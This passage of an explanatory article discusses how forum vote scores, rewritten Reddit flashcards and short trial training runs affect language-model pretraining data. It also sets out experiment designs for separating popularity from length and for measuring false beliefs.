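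A more detailed score did help. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used a scale about ten times finer and got an average of 47.3. The model reached the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Using the score and the address together gave an early boost but no lasting gain over ordinary training.

### What a model would learn from vote labels

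A vote score would be a convenient label because archives already contain it and it has many levels. However, it depends partly on timing and exposure, so it would be less informative than its fine scale suggests. The educational score in Fan's experiments, by contrast, came from a program that read the text, so pages with similar scores had something in common that a model could learn to recognize.

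It would also teach the model to imitate popularity. If a developer labels scores of 5 or more as "high" in the earlier example about certificate checks, a model that matches the training text perfectly would give these probabilities:

| Label before the answer | Answers that turn off the check | Safe answers | Best probability for the unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Low | 10 | 8 | 56% |
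| None | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Prompting this model with "high" gives the same bad advice as deleting every answer that scored below 5. The model has learned from those answers, but the prompt steers it away from them. "Low" would be the better prompt for this question, although nobody would want to use it for every question. If a specialist labelled the answers "safe" and "unsafe" instead, the best probability for the unsafe advice after the "safe" label would be zero.

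The meaning of "high" also depends on the forum. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) gives a language model a highly upvoted Reddit comment, the comment before it and a description of the forum, and has it name up to three traits that may explain the votes. These traits are guesses rather than voters' own reports, but it makes sense to examine each forum separately. A joke may do well on one forum and badly on another, and a model trained with a single label for both would learn a blend of the two forums' preferences.

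A developer who still wants to use votes can make the label more informative. Ranking each answer against others posted in the same thread at about the same time removes some of the effect of luck on its score. Adding the forum's name lets the model learn what voters on each forum like. Accuracy needs its own label, even if experts can check only a small part of the archive, because a model can't learn the difference between "popular" and "correct" from a label that combines them.

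The score can also go after the text, so that the model learns to predict it. In *Beyond URLs*, the rounded educational score gave an average of 47.1 when placed there, better than when it came first. If the score came from votes, the model would practise judging what readers like without having a "high" label to follow when it writes. None of these experiments tried this with votes, and a model that learns to predict popularity well may still use that knowledge in its answers.

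### Rewriting Reddit threads as questions

The Olmo 3 team wanted midtraining text that would help its models with multiple-choice questions. It picked Reddit forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn pairs of posts and comments into such questions, using seven formats for variety. The resulting dataset, *Reddit-to-Flashcards*, has 21.6 billion tokens. The final midtraining mix included 5.9 billion of them, in about 101 million documents averaging 58 tokens each.

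Ettinger and colleagues tested the flashcards by comparing a model trained on equal parts flashcards and web text with one trained on web text alone. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Web text only | With flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (school science, multiple choice) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Short written answers | 53.4 | 52.5 |
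| Basic skills | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Programming in several languages | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming in Python) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The flashcards helped most on tests with a similar format. The model gained 3.2 points on MMLU but lost almost a point on tests where it had to write short answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the format rather than from Reddit users' knowledge. The team's trials of an Nvidia collection also suggest that the format matters. The collection has five sets of AI-written text. The question-and-answer set helped, but the other four, which included summaries and lists of facts, did worse than ordinary web pages.

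Two more runs would show how much Reddit contributes. One would use the same Reddit threads without rewriting them, and the other would use flashcards made from an encyclopedia on the same subjects. If the encyclopedia flashcards raise MMLU just as much, a developer can get the same gain from a source with fewer popular mistakes.

Rewriting can leave such mistakes in place or make them harder to notice. GPT-4o-mini's input was a post and a comment, so it would not have included a correction made elsewhere in the thread. A quiz answer also leaves out phrases like "I think" or "this worked on my old boiler", and a reader can't tell whether the comment behind it dates from 2012 or 2022.

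The wrong options can also teach the model errors. In the boiler example, the rewriter might include "replace the expansion vessel" as a plausible wrong option. The model would then learn to reject the engineer's diagnosis, which is worse than leaving the diagnosis out of the training text.

A rewriting model may also correct some errors and add others. Let e be the share of comments that are wrong, f the share of those errors that the rewriter fixes, and g the share of correct comments that it spoils. The share of wrong questions is then

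e·(1 − f) + (1 − e)·g.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 15 percent of comments are wrong, and that the rewriter fixes a third of those errors but spoils 2 percent of the correct comments. After rewriting, 11.7 percent would be wrong, or nearly 12 million in a collection of 101 million. The remaining errors probably won't be random. The rewriter also learned from the web, so it is most likely to miss the mistakes that many people make.

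The team had a better safeguard for some other kinds of text. It generated reasoning problems whose answers a program could check, and threw away every solution that failed. A program can't check a claim about medieval history this way, but a developer who turns forum threads into questions can at least store the thread's address, date and vote score with each question. Specialists can then compare a few hundred questions with the original threads, and if they find a common error, the developer can remove every question that came from the same source.

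Rewriting can spread a forum's style even when the forum's text is missing. Olmo 3's developers had a model add exercises to scientific papers to teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents. One of the 12 exercise formats was an explanation in the style of Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum whose text also helped train the quality classifier.

### Short trial runs

The Olmo 3 team calls tests like the flashcard comparison microanneals. That test used 5 billion tokens of candidate text and 5 billion of web text, amounts the team sometimes halved for small datasets. Without the web-only control run, a developer could mistake the benefit of further training on any text for a benefit of the new text.

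These runs take little enough compute to repeat often. The team did more than 80 to compare 25 sources of mathematical text. It then put the sources that did well into a full trial with 100 billion tokens, because text that helps by itself may add little to a mixture or interfere with something else. The team ran five rounds of these larger trials and briefly post-trained the resulting models to see whether the gains would last.

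The larger trials showed trade-offs that an average score can hide. A mixture without mathematics, code and reasoning text scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture. A mixture with extra mathematics and code scored 60.8 on mathematics, but its score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6.

Small differences may be due to chance. The team midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the order of the text. A model made by averaging the two beat one by 2.9 points on mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs were 1.3 points apart. The flashcards lowered the GSM8K score by 1.2 points. The models and tests differ, but a developer shouldn't rely on a change that small without repeating the run.

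Formatting can also outweigh the effect of the content. When the team included special chat markers in some instruction data, the model began to print them in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. With ordinary words in place of the markers, it scored 46. A developer comparing two sets of forum text should therefore format both the same way.

### A test that separates popularity from length

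A short trial run can show whether a forum's text is worth adding, but not whether the forum's reward scheme made that text better or worse. The tweet-training experiment went further by selecting for popularity and length separately, but it did not control for subject or author. A fuller test would compare texts with each combination of popularity and length, matched on subject and author.

The developer starts with an unfiltered archive and sorts its answers into four groups: short and unpopular, short and popular, long and unpopular, and long and popular. "Short" could mean under 100 tokens and "long" over 300. An answer should count as popular if it has a high score compared with other answers posted in the same thread at about the same time. For each topic and year, every group should have the same number of tokens, and no author should supply more than a few answers.

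Each of the first four runs then uses 5 billion tokens from one group and the same 5 billion tokens of web text. A fifth uses 10 billion tokens of web text. Doing each run three times makes 15 in total. Together, they take about 9 × 10^20 operations for a 1-billion-parameter model, less than half a percent of the operations needed for one pass through Olmo 3's corpus with a 7-billion-parameter model.

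Suppose the four groups produce models that give a popular wrong answer to the following shares of test questions:

| Length of answers | Unpopular | Popular |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 38% |
| Long | 26% | 28% |

Popularity adds 8 points among short answers and 2 among long ones, an average of 5. Shortness adds 4 points among unpopular answers and 10 among popular ones, an average of 7. Someone who compared only short popular answers with long unpopular ones would find a 12-point gap and might attribute all of it to popularity. The crossed design also shows that popularity is more harmful in short answers, so filtering out short popular answers would make more sense than filtering out all popular answers.

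When the groups have the same number of tokens, the models trained on short answers see five times as many answers, because five billion tokens hold about 62 million answers of 80 tokens but only 12.5 million of 400. The developer can repeat the test with the same number of answers in each group, using web text to make up the missing tokens. If the apparent effect of length disappears, the number of answers probably caused it.

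### What to measure

Benchmark scores are easy to obtain, provided that the developer first removes any test questions from the training text. Ettinger and colleagues found whole test sets inside existing text collections. Scores on some tests, including one of reading comprehension, dropped substantially once they removed the matches. People also post exam questions on forums, so a forum archive may contain more of them than a developer expects. A low loss on held-out text is not enough to judge a model by, because in Gao's experiments two models with the same average test score had clearly different losses.

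To measure false beliefs, specialists can write questions to which the forum's popular answer is wrong. They should word each question in several ways and include some that resemble nothing on the forum. Instead of just recording which answer a model gives, the developer can calculate

bits per byte of the correct answer − bits per byte of the popular wrong answer.

A positive result means that the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, after adjusting for length. This measure can detect a change that doesn't alter the model's first choice, such as a fall in the wrong answer's probability from 80 to 60 percent.

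With 300 questions and error rates around 30 percent, the margin of error on the average effect of popularity is about 5 points, not counting differences between training runs, so the invented 5-point effect would be barely detectable. With 1,200 questions, the margin falls to about 2.6 points.

Tone needs a separate measure, because a model can give the same correct advice modestly or with contempt. The developer can have each model answer 500 ordinary questions and ask people to rate the replies for confidence, hostility and use of caveats, without telling them which model wrote each reply. Confidence in wrong answers deserves special attention. The developer should then give all the models the same post-training and repeat the tests, because a difference that disappears after post-training matters much less to users.

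Even this test measures the effect of selecting popular text, not the effect of rewarding writers. To measure the effect of rewards, one group would have to contain text by writers randomly chosen to receive a reward, and the other text by writers who weren't chosen. The Reddit Gold experiment rewarded 905 posts. If each award led to ten more posts of 100 tokens, that would be less than a million tokens, far short of the 5 billion needed. Only a platform could run a large enough experiment.

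A partial substitute is to have a model rewrite one set of answers in two styles, for example with and without the confident opening that voters reward. Specialists would check a sample to make sure that both versions make the same claims. Any difference between models trained on the two versions would then come from the style, though a real reward scheme might produce a larger or smaller difference.

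### Why small models can mislead

Small trial models are often good enough for ranking mixtures. Chen and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same mixtures and compared their rankings with those of 1-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million, the size recommended in an earlier method. These correlations are for average scores on ordinary tests, with mixtures of web topics, so they don't show that a small model would correctly predict a change in false beliefs or tone.

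The same text may also have opposite effects on small and large models. In the no-filter scaling study, unfiltered text held back the smallest models but eventually gave larger ones better results. The effect of labels may depend on model size too. Gao's source names seemed to help models with at least a billion parameters more than the 600-million-parameter one, and the tendency to rely on a trustworthy tag first became noticeable at about a billion. A trial with a 100-million-parameter model could therefore suggest that labels are useless even if they would help a larger one.

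Repetition is another common reason for a reversal. If a developer has 8.1 trillion tokens and trains for 4.5 trillion tokens on only the top 5 percent of pages, about 405 billion tokens, the model will see each page about 11 times. A trial run of 100 billion tokens wouldn't repeat any of those pages, so the strict filter would look better than it is. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the pool in proportion to the training run. In this example, the trial would use 9 billion tokens of top pages and repeat them about 11 times.

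The effect of reweighting topics can also depend on the stage of training. The topic shares that helped Olmo 3 in pretraining were no better than the natural shares when the team tried them on the web text for midtraining.

A developer can check whether the effect reverses as models get larger by running the crossed test at three sizes, such as 150 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. If popular text raises false beliefs by 8, 6 and 5 points, the effect will probably persist in a somewhat larger model. If the figures are 8, 3 and −1, the effect has reversed at the largest size and the smaller models' results were misleading. The developer should then at least repeat the comparison between popular and unpopular text at the largest size they can train.
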